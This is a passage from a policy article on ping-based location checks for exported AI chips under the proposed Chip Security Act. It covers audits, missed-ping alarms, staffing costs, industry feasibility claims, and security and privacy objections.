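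| Company attestation | Three months | About 91 days | Depends on the company's honesty and records |
| Ping | One day | 1 day | Works only on powered, connected chips |

Rehman argues that audits have to be random or at very short notice, because an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can rearrange the evidence. For example, according to Avellar and Grunewald, the defendants in the Supermicro indictment allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas that carried manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The replicas would have failed immediately if the inspectors had asked each server's chips to sign a challenge, which a replica cannot do even with a copied serial number.

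A ping would also help catch a front company that registers its chips truthfully and later ships them to China. With daily pings, if the company unplugs the chips on 3 March, they miss the check on 4 March. An overseer that waits for seven days of missed pings before raising an alarm would still raise it by 11 March. The chips could have reached China by then, so daily pings don't guarantee that anyone can stop the shipment. But investigators would start with the owner, the building and a date, which they did not have in the Megaspeed case.

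### Chips that do not answer

When a chip stops responding, it is hard to tell why, because chips go offline for many innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 chips would replace about 450 a year, or slightly more than one a day. Maintenance, power cuts and network faults must take far more chips offline for shorter periods.

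How many chips stop responding, and for how long, helps to separate these cases. One chip that stops responding is probably broken, whereas 1,000 chips that stop together and stay unresponsive for a week have probably moved or lost power. The overseer can then ask for an explanation. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using pings to detect anomalies first, then following up by video or in person. In a video check, staff carry a camera through the data centre while an auditor tells them which racks to open or asks them to hold up a code, which makes a prepared recording or an AI-generated video harder to use. The auditor could do this on the day of the alarm, long before an inspector could reach the site.

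Chips in transit or in a warehouse can't respond to pings, so a smuggler can divert them before installation without causing a missed ping. The crated servers that BIS inspectors found in Malaysia would not have responded, whatever their destination. It would help to require exporters to show that chips are responding within 90 days of delivery, or explain why not, because a front company could then not leave them in crates indefinitely. The company would still have up to 90 days to ship the chips elsewhere, which is enough time to do so.

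BIS staff also have to investigate chips that stop responding. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would create work for ten full-time employees and cost $12 million through 2031. Those employees would also have to write the regulations, process licence applications and report to Congress. If 0.1% of 5 million chips stopped responding without explanation each month, they would have 5,000 to account for. Many would belong to the same few sites, which would make the task easier, but recognising a problem could easily take longer than the ping and the report combined.

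Even a perfect location check does not show who is using a chip remotely, which the November 2026 rule regulates separately.

### Is it feasible?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview in MIT Technology Review, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives privately answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

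Foster co-sponsors the bill, so his account deserves some caution, but Nvidia later required customers in dozens of countries to install software that it would be unlikely to impose if it could not work. Other companies have also supported the bill. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* describes a June 2026 letter in which they rejected the claim that it would harm American sales abroad. Supporters think it could help those sales, because Washington would worry less about selling to countries such as Malaysia. The bill's June text asks Commerce to recommend looser controls for chips that carry a security mechanism.

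The objection that the bill is "potentially infeasible" was always weak, because the bill accepts audits and attestations, so any company that can count its chips can comply. It is still fair to call ping-based location checks "untested". Nobody appears to have published results from a large trial, let alone one in which the chips' owner was trying to cheat.

### Security and privacy

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argues that location features would give attackers a new way into chips and could reveal where sensitive computing takes place. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes a similar case. Both responded to versions of the bill that required location verification. The June text states that it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes to hardware,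 "kill switches" that can disable a chip remotely, or anything else that would meaningfully weaken a chip's security.

Nvidia responds that its monitoring program is open source, so customers can inspect it, and read-only, so it can't change how a chip works. That addresses the fear of a hidden remote control, though collecting the locations of many chips in one place is still a risk. But an export regulator needs much less detail than a dashboard provides. A landmark server could report only that a chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore, which would be of little use to a spy looking for a particular data centre.

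Hoefer also objects that smugglers could route pings through other computers or switch them off, leaving honest companies to bear the cost. Rerouting works poorly because the longer path makes the chip look farther away. But switching pings off is easy, and a smuggled chip works just as well without responding to them.

Foster wants to change that in the new year with a stricter bill that would require an advanced chip to have a licence to operate and to prove it before connecting. A smuggler could then no longer keep a chip silent and still use it. But a chip that needs permission to run has something very close to the kill switch that the Chip Security Act avoids, and customers abroad might reasonably hesitate to depend on it.
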